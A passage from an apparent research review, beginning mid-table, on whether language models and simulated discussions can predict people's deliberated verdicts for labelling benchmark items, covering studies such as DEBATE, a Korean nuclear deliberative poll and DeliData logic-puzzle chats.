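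| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Collaborative filtering (SVD) | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| "Clairvoyant" | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| "Clairvoyant mean" | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

Collaborative filtering, the technique used to predict someone's film ratings from those of people with similar tastes, did slightly worse than a simpler regression that pooled all answers to a question and ignored who gave them. The regression cut the error by 29% on Fermi questions and by 10% on political statements. In more familiar terms, its typical miss on a Fermi question was about 31 percentage points, compared with 37 for always predicting 50%.

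With all but 3% of the slow answers masked, the best models kept about two thirds of their advantage over the 50% baseline on Fermi questions and about 70% on political statements. This is the study's most encouraging result for a project with few deliberated verdicts, but it may only show that slow answers differ little from fast ones, in which case a model would lose little by training almost entirely on fast ones. The researchers did not report a persistence baseline, which would have helped to test this explanation.

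The two "clairvoyant" models had access to the correct answers. The plain version predicted that everyone would give the correct answer with full confidence, and it was far worse at predicting people's slow answers than always guessing 50%. Its errors imply that those slow answers gave the correct side an average probability of only about 67% on Fermi questions and 65% on political statements.

The other version, the clairvoyant mean, predicts the average answer people give to true statements when the statement is true, and to false statements when it is false. On politics it beat every real model, so better factual knowledge would have helped those models. On Fermi questions the regression beat it, 0.098 to 0.111. Other people's answers to the same Fermi question were a better guide than the correct answer, presumably because they also reflect how hard or misleading the question is.

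The regression did not use the wording of the questions, and because the split was random, its training data included other people's answers to the test questions. It would have had no information specific to a new item without human answers, so we can infer very little from the results about the 1,800 leftover items of a benchmark.

### What the researchers thought went wrong

Evans and colleagues concluded that their own dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground, for three main reasons.

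Fast and slow answers were too similar. People became more confident with time, but their accuracy improved less than the researchers had hoped. In an earlier pilot with paid online workers, which Evans described in the talk, only 5% to 13% of answers moved from one side of 50% to the other between one time period and the next. Most participants also used much less time than they were allowed, so many of the "slow" answers were not very slow. On political statements, the squared error against the truth tended to rise with time because people's confidence grew faster than their accuracy.

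Differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. The median participant answered five questions, and the researchers could not rule out that the best two thirds of participants were all equally skilled. Collaborative filtering needs stable differences between people, so it had little to learn from. The problem also appeared in *Agree or Disagree* (2018), which used over 100,000 judgments on more than 2,000 assertions. Its best predictions of individual judgments were only slightly better than always choosing the majority answer.

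The models could not use the content of the questions either. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the language models of the time overfitted, learning quirks of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. The researchers thought that millions of questions, or a task better suited to models already trained on other text, might solve this. They considered a solution essential for predicting answers to unseen items.

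### What stronger language models change

Language models have largely removed the last of these obstacles. A current model can understand a new question without having seen thousands like it, and it can do the arithmetic in a Fermi comparison or research a political claim. It can therefore serve as the clairvoyant on most factual questions. Some evidence also suggests that models' answers reflect which questions people find hard. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that models separated the possible answers less sharply on logic problems that people took longer to answer. The relationship held after the analysis controlled for whether the answers were correct.

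Stronger models also need fewer expensive labels. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a fixed budget between good labels at a notional $1 each and unreliable ones at $0.10. They trained Llama-3 8B, a fairly small language model, on yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks. Buying only unreliable labels worked best with $64 or less, a mixture worked best at $256 to $512, and buying only good labels worked best from $1,024 upwards.

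With a larger model, far fewer good labels were enough. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, reached 92% accuracy on a broad exam-style test after training on only ten good examples. This weakens the original argument that a model needs huge numbers of fast answers to learn the task. Fast answers might still be useful as evidence of what people think about a particular item.

These results may not carry over to deliberated verdicts. A small language model produced the low-quality labels that Mallen and Belrose used, and its errors may not resemble those of hurried people. Every task also had a right answer, which the larger model could often work out already, so training only had to bring out that ability. Moral questions have no answer key, so the model has to predict what people would conclude. Understanding the question better does not remove the other two obstacles, which are the similarity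 of fast and slow answers and the noise in individual judgments.

### Fast and slow answers to moral questions

No published study appears to have trained a model on paired fast and slow answers to moral questions. But psychologists have collected such pairs for other reasons, and their results show how much a model could learn.

The usual method is the two-response paradigm. *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (De Neys, 2020) describes its use with sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save five. Participants first answer under a tight deadline while memorising a complex visual pattern, which leaves little capacity for reflection. They then see the dilemma again and can take as long as they want. In the vast majority of cases, people whose final answer was to sacrifice the one had already given that answer at the fast stage. *Advancing theorizing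 about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviews similar studies of logic, morality and cooperation. Some people change their answer after thinking, but this is rare.

Experiments that place different people in different conditions support the same conclusion. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 effects from studies with 14,003 participants in total. Manipulations such as time limits and distracting memory tasks had no statistically significant overall effect on judgments about sacrificial dilemmas.

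This makes the persistence baseline very strong and leaves few changes to learn from. If five people each give a fast and a slow answer to 200 moral items, and 90% of the answers stay the same, persistence is right 90% of the time and a model has only 100 changes to learn from. Some of those changes may be noise. Rehren (2020) compared people's moral judgments over time and found that the changes were hard to explain as people changing their minds in light of reasons.

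Researchers still dispute whether moral judgment involves separate fast and slow processes at all. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue that researchers cannot infer the kind of reasoning from the answer, since an even split between two options could also come from people answering at random. Predicting which answers change doesn't require settling this dispute. But the objection is a good reason to include a control group, as careful deliberative polls do, and to have it answer twice without time to reflect.

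Verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas may also be unusually stable. By contrast, *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (2024) found that people in a cooperation experiment were less willing to impose moral punishment when they had to decide quickly. How people use the extra time could matter too. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that people who thought about their reasons gave more weight to moral norms. But in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) had people examine reasons for and against a choice they had already made in a dilemma, and people usually stuck with it.

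Longer reflection seems able to change people's views more. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, found changes on questions such as abortion and eating meat. The timed studies don't show that deliberation hardly affects moral verdicts, because they give people more time but no new information and nobody to talk to. A benchmark project that used a few extra minutes of solitary thought as its "slow" condition would probably pay more to collect nearly the same answers as in the fast condition.

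### Learning from a person's own reflections

A project can predict people's answers to new cases after having them reflect once on the general issue, rather than giving them more time on every item. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested this with 30 people. Each participant criticised a few examples of an AI agent's behaviour. A language model then guessed which features mattered to them and suggested others they might consider, and the participant replied. The dialogue took about 16 to 18 minutes on average. A language model then used the transcript to predict how that person would label scenarios not in the dialogue.

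Twenty-one participants judged whether an agent in a simulated orchard behaved respectfully. Predictions from the reflective dialogue were right 68% of the time, after adjustment for unequal numbers of the two labels, compared with 59% for predictions from the person's examples and explanations alone. The other nine participants judged dilemmas in which a self-driving car must choose whom to harm, and for them the figures were 65% and 53%. With so few people, the size of the gain for this second group is very uncertain.

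The orchard study also found the stable differences between people that Evans and colleagues could not detect. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own labels reached 59%, while one trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance, despite having 21 times as much data. People agreed more on the car dilemmas, where the pooled network reached 77% and a network trained on one person's 30 labels reached 79%, well above the 65% from the dialogue. The dialogue used only six examples per person, but the result suggests that where plain labels are easy to collect, they can be more useful than a record of someone's reasoning.

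Participants labelled 50 scenarios in about 12 to 14 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds each, so the model was predicting the fast answers of people who had already reflected on the general issue. Labelling a benchmark this way could save time, because people would reflect at length only once for many related items. Blair and colleagues did not test whether these quick labels match what the same people would decide after deliberating on each scenario separately.

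## Models trained on group discussions and tested on new groups and topics

People in the timed experiments worked alone. Two research groups have trained language models on records of people exchanging views, and both tested the models on new people and new questions. Chuang and colleagues simulated whole discussions in the DEBATE benchmark. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) simulates one step of an exchange mediated by a language model.

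### How DEBATE's discussions and simulations worked

Each DEBATE group of four discussed a single statement, such as "Euthanasia can be justified" or "Angels are real". Participants first gave a private opinion on a scale from 1 (certainly disagree) to 6 (certainly agree), with a written reason. In each of the three rounds that followed, they wrote a short public post and then chatted by text with a different member of the group. After the last round, they gave their private opinion again.

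The researchers chose the statements whose answers had varied most in earlier surveys. Many concern morality or policy, but some concern matters of fact, such as whether the position of the planets at a person's birth can influence their personality.

In the simulations, a separate language-model agent played each group member, starting from that person's profile, first opinion and first post. The four agents then wrote all the later posts and replies, and each chose a final opinion. In an easier version of the test, the agents read the real conversation up to each point. A benchmark could not use that version on its leftover items, because no group would have discussed them.

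Chuang and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-4B and Mistral-7B, on the DEBATE data. Each model learned to produce a participant's next message from everything that participant had seen so far. The 75 topics used for training gave 14,662 examples. The training did not reward a model for matching how far a group converged, so any improvement in matching convergence is a by-product. A run took roughly 8 to 13 hours on one graphics processor, which costs very little compared with paying the participants.

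### Three kinds of error

In an invented example of what the benchmark measures, four people start at 1, 2, 5 and 6 on the scale and end at 1, 3, 5 and 6. Their agents start from the same opinions but end at 3, 3, 4 and 4.

The first error is the average distance between each agent's final opinion and the person's. Here the distances are 2, 0, 1 and 2, which average 1.25 points.

The error in the change of opinion compares how far each person moved with how far the agent moved. One person moved up one point and the others did not move, while the agents moved by +2, +1, −1 and −2, so the average error is again 1.25. The two errors match because the agents start from the people's real first opinions. In the DEBATE results, too, models that did badly on one of these measures did almost equally badly on the other.

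The convergence error compares how much the spread of opinions, measured as the standard deviation, changes in the real group and in the simulated group. In the example, the real group's spread falls from 2.06 to 1.92, a drop of 0.14, while the simulated group's spread falls to 0.50, a drop of 1.56. The convergence error is the difference between the two drops, 1.42. The persistence baseline would have done far better on this group, with errors of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.14.

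Chuang and colleagues also report the average change in spread across all groups. This is an easier test, because a simulation that produces too much convergence in some groups and too little in others can still match the human average.

### Results on new groups and new topics

The table gives the results for private opinions in full simulations. Each cell shows the figure before and after fine-tuning.

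| Model and test | Final opinion error | Change of opinion error | Convergence error | Average change in spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, new groups | 1.81 → 0.98 | 1.73 → 0.90 | 0.80 → 0.56 | −0.35 → −0.06 |
| Qwen, new groups | 1.53 → 1.15 | 1.48 → 1.09 | 0.81 → 0.68 | −0.58 → −0.08 |
| Mistral, new groups | 1.47 → 1.25 | 1.26 → 1.18 | 0.77 → 0.69 | −0.48 → −0.22 |
| *Real participants, new groups* | | | | −0.10 |
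| Llama, new topics | 1.82 → 1.04 | 1.79 → 0.99 | 0.86 → 0.72 | −0.47 → −0.12 |
| Qwen, new topics | 1.47 → 1.17 | 1.38 → 1.18 | 0.78 → 0.72 | −0.67 → −0.30 |
| Mistral, new topics | 1.62 → 1.28 | 1.43 → 1.25 | 0.86 → 0.69 | −0.62 → −0.20 |
| *Real participants, new topics* | | | | −0.08 |

Fine-tuning reduced every error in the table. On unseen topics, it cut Llama's error in final opinions by 43% and the other two models' by about 20%. Public posts also improved in nearly every comparison, although Mistral's convergence error for posts on unseen topics rose from 0.79 to 0.81.

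The fine-tuned models predicted final opinions almost as well on unseen topics as on familiar ones, with errors only 0.03 to 0.07 points higher. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different statements, and some may be harder to predict. Still, it suggests that the models mostly learned how people behave in such discussions, including how rarely they change their opinions by much, and learned much less about particular issues. That knowledge transfers well to new topics, but it doesn't help a model predict what people would conclude about a question when the model doesn't have their first opinions.

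Realistic convergence on familiar topics did not always carry over to new ones. In fine-tuned Qwen's simulated groups, spread fell by an average of 0.08 on familiar topics, close to the 0.10 in real groups. On unseen topics it fell by 0.30, more than three times as much as in real groups. Someone who tested only new groups would have concluded that fine-tuning had solved the problem of excess convergence. Mistral's groups converged too much on both tests, by about the same amount.

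On unseen topics, the fine-tuned Llama's simulated groups converged by 0.12 on average, close to the human 0.08, but its convergence error was 0.72. So the model came close to the average change in disagreement but was often wrong about how much a particular group's disagreement would shrink or grow. A benchmark would need accurate predictions for particular groups, since the panels' level of disagreement matters separately for each item.

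The true errors are probably somewhat larger than the published ones, for two reasons. First, the researchers saved a copy of each model after every pass through the training data and kept the copy that did best on examples from the test set. A cleaner test would have used separate data to choose the copy, but with only three to five to choose from, this probably lowered the published errors only slightly. Second, some of the 107 topics are very similar, such as "Sex before marriage can be justified" and "Having casual sex can be justified", and a split by topic can put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

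The reported significance tests cover only Llama on familiar topics. In that setting, the error in predicting private final opinions fell by 0.67 to 1.08 points (95% interval), so the improvement is statistically significant.

### Why simulated groups agree too much

Before fine-tuning, all three models showed over-convergence, meaning the simulated participants' opinions ended closer together than the real participants' did. Chuang and colleagues checked several mundane explanations. A language model had labelled the opinions in many of the texts, so they had people label 20 groups by hand. By those labels, the spread of private opinions fell by 0.11 in the real groups and 0.33 in the simulated ones. Changing the randomness of Llama's output did not remove the effect, and the simulated participants barely drifted off topic.

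Over-convergence is associated with over-responsiveness, in which agents move too far toward the people they talk to. The researchers compared each participant's change of opinion with the initial gap between that participant and their first partner. In the models that over-converged most, agents also moved most strongly toward their partner.

One participant began at 1 on the scale, firmly disagreeing that news organisations report well on government leaders, and was still at 1 after arguing with three partners. The untrained Llama agent discussed proposals for watchdogs and fact-checkers and finished at 6, in strong agreement. The fine-tuned agent finished at 1, like the participant, but its conversation was unrealistic. At one point, the two agents repeated nearly the same sentence to each other several times. The simulated discussion may therefore have had little effect on the correct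 final opinion, and fine-tuning could have improved the results mainly by teaching the agents to keep their first opinion.

In another check that supports this reading, the researchers removed the first private opinion and first post from the memory of agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The spread of private opinions then fell by 0.59 instead of 0.32. An agent's main protection against being persuaded to change its opinion seems to be a written reminder of what the person it simulates thinks.

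Simulated groups can also converge on the wrong opinion. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents exchange messages over several rounds and scored the opinion in each message. The agents usually reached a consensus, and the opinion they settled on depended strongly on the subject and the models' own biases, and hardly at all on their starting opinions. There is a hint of the same problem in DEBATE, where, in a subset of 39 groups, real participants' private opinions moved 0.36 points toward disagreement on average, while the untrained Llama agents' moved 0.14 points toward agreement. A label from such a simulation may reflect the language model's opinion more than what a panel would decide.

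How much over-convergence matters depends on the target. In the invented group, the agents end at 3, 3, 4 and 4, which is still a two-two split, so a majority label would not change. A label that records the distribution would show four people with mild views, when the real group has firm supporters and a firm opponent. Over-convergence would also mislead maintainers who publish labels only when the simulated panel agrees, because they would publish labels for some of the most contested items in the benchmark.

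### A formula that ignores the conversation

The DeGroot averaging formula, which puts a weight of about 0.93 on a person's own view, is a useful check on these results because it ignores what was said in the discussion. The version that Chuang and colleagues tested uses only the first of each person's three partners, in all three rounds. They chose the weight that minimised the squared error in predicting final private opinions in the training groups.

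If a person at 6 has a partner at 2, the formula predicts that the person will move to 5.7 after one round and 5.3 after three. With a partner at 4, the predicted shift after three rounds is about a third of a point. For most participants, then, the formula's prediction is almost the same as their first answer.

Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that such a formula can be competitive with language models at predicting how opinions move. They argue for language models partly because the formula cannot write text, which matters for studying online conversations. Writing text matters much less for a benchmark that uses only the final opinions, so DEBATE gives the benchmark's maintainers little reason to prefer a fine-tuned model over a formula with a single fitted number.

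Fine-tuned Llama could compare even less favourably with pure persistence, whose error is the average distance that people moved. On unseen topics, the model missed the final private opinion by 1.04 points on average, so it would do worse than persistence if people moved by less than that on average. This seems likely because the human groups' opinions were mostly entrenched. The high weight on people's own views does not prove it, though, because the weight measures only the first partner's influence, and people may also change their answers for other reasons or for none.

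The language models were at a disadvantage to the formula because each agent gave a single, partly random answer, while the formula has no randomness. Averaging the answers from several simulations of the same group would probably reduce the models' error.

The formula is limited because it moves partners toward each other, so it almost always predicts less disagreement and leaves the group's average nearly unchanged. Real deliberation can also increase disagreement, as it did on many questions in the 2022 Meta poll. A language model that could predict which questions would divide people further would be useful, even if it predicted the typical participant no better than the formula does. The large convergence errors in DEBATE suggest that the fine-tuned models cannot yet do this.

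### Standing in for an absent participant

Jarrett and colleagues had a narrower task, and used data from an AI mediation project that Tessler and colleagues published in 2024. Groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom considered a divisive political question, such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million. Each person wrote an opinion, and a language model with 70 billion parameters, acting as mediator, turned the opinions into a draft statement that the group might accept. Each person then critiqued the draft, and the model revised it.

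The members never saw one another's opinions or critiques. They learned about the rest of the group only from the draft, so this is a more limited form of deliberation than DEBATE's conversations. The resulting statement is also prose, which a benchmark would have to convert into a verdict.

Jarrett and colleagues wanted a model that could write the critique an absent person would have written. They had 1,662 episodes, each with one group working on one question. They trained on 1,332 and tested on the other 330, with no person or question in both sets. This rules out the simplest leaks, but similar questions could still appear in both sets. The pool probably contains many similar questions, because a language model generated all 5,645 of them from 175 handwritten examples. Jarrett and colleagues also used the 330 test episodes to decide when to stop training, as Chuang and colleagues did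 with their test data.

Jarrett and colleagues generated the critiques with two versions of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters. Each version received the question, the absent person's opinion on it, and the draft statement. The researchers also tried adding various kinds of background. The person's own opinions and critiques on other questions helped most. Adding demographic details to those made almost no difference, and using demographic details instead worked much worse.

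The published example is about the wealth tax. The participant's real critique accepted the tax but warned that wealthy people would leave if it were too severe. The larger fine-tuned model produced the same warning. The smaller one produced only praise for the draft, and both untrained models produced attacks on the idea of the tax itself. The larger model's success is less impressive because the participant mentions in the critique having made the same point earlier, so the model could have taken the warning from its input.

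### When the approval is also a prediction

Jarrett and colleagues argue that copying a person's exact words is the wrong goal. Much of the wording makes no difference to the outcome, so an exact match asks for too much. In another way it asks for too little, because small errors in a critique can grow once the mediator acts on them. They therefore judge a simulated critique by its result. The mediator writes one revised statement from the real critiques and another from the simulated ones, and the comparison is

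discrepancy = average of (approval of the statement from simulated critiques − approval of the statement from real critiques)

taken over the people whose critiques the model replaced. A good stand-in gives a discrepancy close to zero.

Predicted approval fell significantly when untrained models replaced either one critique or all of the group's critiques, but fell little or not at all when fine-tuned models did. A second test used Google's larger PaLM 2 model to judge how well the new statements compared with those from the real critiques. When only one critique was replaced, the choice of model made little difference. The mediator tends to disregard critiques that are inconsistent with the rest, so one bad critique has a limited effect. When every critique was replaced, which was a harder test, the larger fine-tuned model did notably better than the others.

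The approval figures for the new statements came from another language model, not from the participants. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, 2022) describes this kind of model, which learns from people's ratings to predict how much a given person will like a given statement. The mediating system scores candidate statements for every member of the group, combines the scores by a chosen rule, and ranks the candidates. The rule could, for instance, favour the highest average or give extra weight to the least satisfied member.

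There is good evidence that these predictions are informative. People preferred the system's statements to those of an ordinary prompted language model more than 70% of the time, and to the best human-written opinions more than 65% of the time. The system also clearly beat a version without the final ranking step, which relies on predicted approval. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to dissent from the result. In the later project by Tessler and colleagues, people preferred the mediator's statements to those of human mediators.

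These experiments show that the approval model is good at choosing among statements for people whose opinions it has been given. But Jarrett and colleagues needed it to do a harder task, detecting small differences in approval between two statements that the same mediator had written from slightly different critiques. They describe the model as a stand-in for human endorsement and call for tests with real people.

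Using one model to score another is especially risky when the two are related. The mediator, the critique-writing models and the approval model are all versions of Chinchilla, and the mediator was trained to win as much approval as possible. If all three share an error about what people like, such as overrating vague compromise, the simulated critiques will steer the mediator toward vague statements and the approval model will score them highly. The measure, as described, is also an average difference, so it could be near zero even for a statement that some people like more than the original and others like less.

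The researchers could show participants both statements at the end of a session, without saying which is which, and ask them to rate each one. Even a few hundred real ratings would show how far off the approval model is on average, and the correction for predicted labels would apply in the same way. They could also test whether the critiques are needed by giving the mediator each person's first opinion a second time in place of a critique, which is the closest thing to a persistence baseline in this setting.

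### The cost of asking for first opinions

Both studies give the model each participant's own opinion on the new question, so neither shows that a model can label an item from its text alone.

With one group of four on each of the 1,800 leftover items, the maintainers would have to collect 7,200 opinions with reasons. At DEBATE's rate of pay, holding the discussions would cost about $33,000. If a first opinion, a reason and a short post take three minutes, collecting only those would cost about $3,600. The saving would be much larger if the alternative were a weekend event with briefing materials and experts. However, the same $3,600 also pays for the persistence baseline, which needs no training or deliberated subset, so the model has to beat that baseline to be worth using.

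A model that worked from text alone would also have to predict the first opinions and then simulate the discussion from them, so errors in the predictions would carry over into the simulation. The GPT-4o-mini agents give some idea of the risk, since their groups converged almost twice as much when their first opinions were removed. Agents with predicted opinions would at least have a starting position, but nobody appears to have tested this on DEBATE.

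The results on background information suggest a way to try this. Maintainers could recruit a fixed panel, have each member write opinions on a few dozen items, and use those texts to predict what the same people would think about the rest. Such texts seem to be much more informative than age, income or party, and they would only need to be collected once, however large the benchmark grew. Jarrett and colleagues found them useful for writing critiques when the model also had the person's opinion on the question at hand, so their value without that opinion is unknown. Surveys offer far more data for testing this first stage, because they record many people's answers to many questions.

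## Simulated deliberations compared with real ones

The maintainers could also try to label the 1,800 leftover items by simulating deliberations, which requires no training. An off-the-shelf language model plays every member of a panel, and the simulated members' final votes determine the label. All 200 human verdicts would then be available for checking and correcting the labels. Three recent studies compared such simulations with real deliberations: a national poll on nuclear power, a large set of group chats about a logic puzzle, and a dozen citizens' assemblies.

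The agents in a simulated deliberation may start from opinions that the public doesn't hold, or they may start from the public's actual opinions and then change them in ways that people don't. Maintainers can fix the first problem by paying to survey people on each item, but that wouldn't fix the second problem.

### The Shin-Kori poll

The 2017 Korean deliberative poll asked its panel whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The panel answered a survey before receiving any information, again after presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day session. Jang and colleagues tracked the resume share, the percentage choosing "resume" among those who chose a side.

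The researchers built 498 agents for each of six language models, using the first-survey records of real respondents. An agent's profile gave the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion on the reactors. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then debated for three rounds in groups of six. The last two columns of the table show variations on the debate, one in which the agents could not see each other's messages and one in which the prompt stated the real respondent's first answer.

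| Resume share (%) | First survey | After reading | After debate | After debating alone | After debate, first answer stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Real panel* | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
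| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

After the ordinary debate, all six models produced a majority for halting construction, while the real panel favoured resuming it. The closest simulation missed the panel's final share by 10 points, and the average miss was 18 points. Assuming that the final share would equal the share in the second survey would have missed by 0.1 point, and using the first survey instead would have missed by 2.2 points.

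The resume share excludes undecided people, which makes persistence look more accurate than it was. At the first survey, 35.8% of the panel was undecided, compared with 3.3% at the end. Support for resuming therefore rose from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel, which persistence could not have predicted. When Jang and colleagues let agents reserve judgment, the undecided share fell during the simulation in all six models, as it did in the real panel. But the starting share ranged from 11% to 67% across models, and the final share from 0% to 27%.

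### Errors at the start and errors in the change

Adding each model's total change to the panel's true starting share of 57.0% gives a rough idea of where the errors arose. DeepSeek-V4.1 would have ended at 58.9%, GPT-4.1-mini at 62.9% and GPT-6-sol at 54.2%, all within 5 points of the real result, so most of their error came from their agents' starting opinions. The other three models would still have missed by 17 to 48 points because their agents turned against the reactors as they read and debated.

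The calculation assumes that the agents would have changed by the same amount from a different starting point. Another experiment by Jang and colleagues makes this doubtful. They had GPT-6-sol agents debate Korean environmental and family policies in groups that began unanimously on one side, evenly split, or unanimously on the other. On six of seven questions, all three kinds of group ended in nearly the same place, sometimes with a majority for a position that no agent had held at the start. On five of the seven, the Korean public's opinion lay outside the range of those endpoints. Two of the Shin-Kori simulations are consistent with this pattern, since GPT-6-luna and Qwen-3.8-flash started with large majorities for resuming and ended at 45% and 43%. If a model's discussions end in the same place wherever they start, giving the agents people's true first opinions will not be enough to make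 the simulation accurate.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, separated the two kinds of error more directly. They asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, on a five-point scale. The participants then read three Reddit comments on each topic and answered again. A language model received each participant's profile and the same comments, and predicted the second answer.

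When the models also had the person's true first answer, five of the six made predictions with no significant lean in either direction. When the models had to predict the first answer too, all six failed. Removing demographic and personality details from the profile had no consistent effect, so the models' success depended mostly on having the first answer.

Predictions for individuals were still often wrong. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest lean of the six models, about 0.01 points, but missed individual answers by 0.82 points on average. The most accurate model missed by 0.64. All six changed opinions more often than people did and in smaller steps. Their rankings of which comments were convincing were almost unrelated to the participants' rankings. Like the DEBATE results, the main results of Pohl and colleagues don't include persistence. Their participants only read comments, so the study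 tests how well models predict reactions to arguments, not to a conversation.

### Agents that cannot hear one another

Agents in a simulated debate can change their opinions without influencing one another. Jang and colleagues tested for this by rerunning the debates as monologues, in which each agent saw only its own earlier messages. In the Shin-Kori simulation, the final shares of agents who favored resuming construction were within 9 percentage points of those from the ordinary debates. In the policy debates, for five of the six models, the average final split in a group of six agents was within half an agent of the split after ordinary debate. Agents changed sides in 39% to 44% of cases when they were alone, and in 41% to 50% when they could read each other's messages.

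Seeing the other agents' messages made some difference in individual groups. With GPT-6-sol, the difference between the debate and the monologue was about a third of an agent larger than the difference between two runs of the same monologue. Most of this came from the one question on which the agents had been divided before the debate. On the others, the model leaned so strongly towards one side that the agents mostly reached it without seeing each other's messages.

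Reminding agents of their position had a much larger effect. In the policy debates, 40% to 49% of agents abandoned their first answer when the prompt did not mention it, compared with 0% to 15% when a single line in the first round stated it. In the Shin-Kori simulation, when the prompt stated the real respondent's first answer, five of the six models produced a majority for resuming, as in the real panel. But this happened mostly because the agents adopted whatever position the prompt gave them. Among agents whose own answer after reading contradicted the line in the prompt, 88% to 100% ended on the side stated in the prompt. The result is close to persistence but less accurate, with errors of 5 to 16 points.

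Jang and colleagues also tested whether the source of an argument mattered. Each agent read an argument against its current position. Among GPT-6-sol agents, 93% switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own from the previous turn, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert, and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. In all six models, attributing the argument to another participant made it less effective than giving no source. This shows that the agents give little weight to other participants' arguments, which are what a simulated debate is supposed to add. There is no matching test with people, so the result can't be compared with human behaviour.

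The models might also have remembered the real poll. When asked, all six correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. The researchers therefore repeated the simulation with a fictional plant name. No model came more than 2 points closer to the real panel, and three moved further away, with GPT-6-luna falling from 45% to 19%. Familiarity with the real case may have helped some models, but not enough to get the panel's majority right.

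These results concern a single poll question, and the simulated session was much more limited than the real one. The panel had study materials, presentations, questions to experts and moderated discussion over three days, while the agents had two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each. Reading the summaries reduced support for resuming in five of the six models, whereas the real materials slightly increased it among people. Some of that difference may come from the summaries themselves. Fuller materials might bring the agents closer to the panel, but the short summaries do not explain the gap of up to 32 points that existed before the agents read anything.

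### Replaying discussions of a logic puzzle

In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave agents the right starting point by design. The study used DeliData, a public collection of 500 group chats about the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards and a rule, such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other," and must choose which cards to turn over to test it. For this rule, the correct choice is every vowel and every odd number, and most people get it wrong.

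Shao set aside 100 groups for testing and created one agent for each participant, starting from the cards the participant had chosen before the discussion. Without these starting choices, the language model would have solved the puzzle far more often than people do, and the simulated groups would have improved for the wrong reason. Each agent could write a message or pass on each turn, and had to give a final selection. Shao ran a DeepSeek model in both an ordinary chat mode and a reasoning mode.

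The main measure was full consensus, meaning that every member of a group ended with the same selection, right or wrong. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had written something, 51% reached full consensus. Simulated versions of the same groups reached it 85% of the time in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. The gaps were 34 percentage points (95% interval 19 to 49) for chat mode and 44 points (30 to 59) for reasoning mode.

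The agents converged too much even though they started from people's real first answers, so the excess agreement must come from how their answers changed. A smaller test with Qwen3-14B, from another family of models, also found too much agreement. The agents also held on to their starting answers less than they were told to. Only 35% in chat mode and 17% in reasoning mode kept theirs to the end.

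### How the scoring rule changes the rate of consensus

The human figure of 51% depends heavily on how Shao counted. For example, in a hypothetical group of four, three people discuss the cards and agree on a pair, while the fourth writes nothing. DeliData records each person's latest selection, so the silent member's first answer stays on record. If that answer differs from the pair, the group has no consensus under this carry-forward rule, but it is unanimous if only people who wrote something count.

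| Rule for counting full consensus | Groups | Human groups in full consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's last recorded selection | 100 | 24% |
| Selections that people actually submitted | 98 | 52% |
| Only people who wrote at least one message | 100 | 57% |
| Only groups in which everyone wrote a message | 45 | 51% |

The choice of rule has such a large effect because about a fifth of the participants never wrote anything. The choice also changes how hard the prediction problem appears to be. A program that always predicted "no consensus" would be right for 76% of the 100 groups under the first rule and 43% under the third, although the discussions are the same.

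The carry-forward rule also affects comparisons between people and agents. Agents stayed silent in only 0.2% of cases and always had to submit a final answer, so the same code measured different things for the two groups. With the rule applied to all 100 groups, the gap in chat mode was 62 points. It fell to 34 points when participation was matched, so almost half of the apparent over-convergence disappeared.

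Before panels meet, the maintainers of a benchmark with a "consensus" label must decide whether silent members count, how to treat members who leave early, and whether everyone has to submit a final answer. Otherwise two teams could study the same panels and give the same item opposite labels. A model trained on one team's labels would then seem to fail when tested against the other's.

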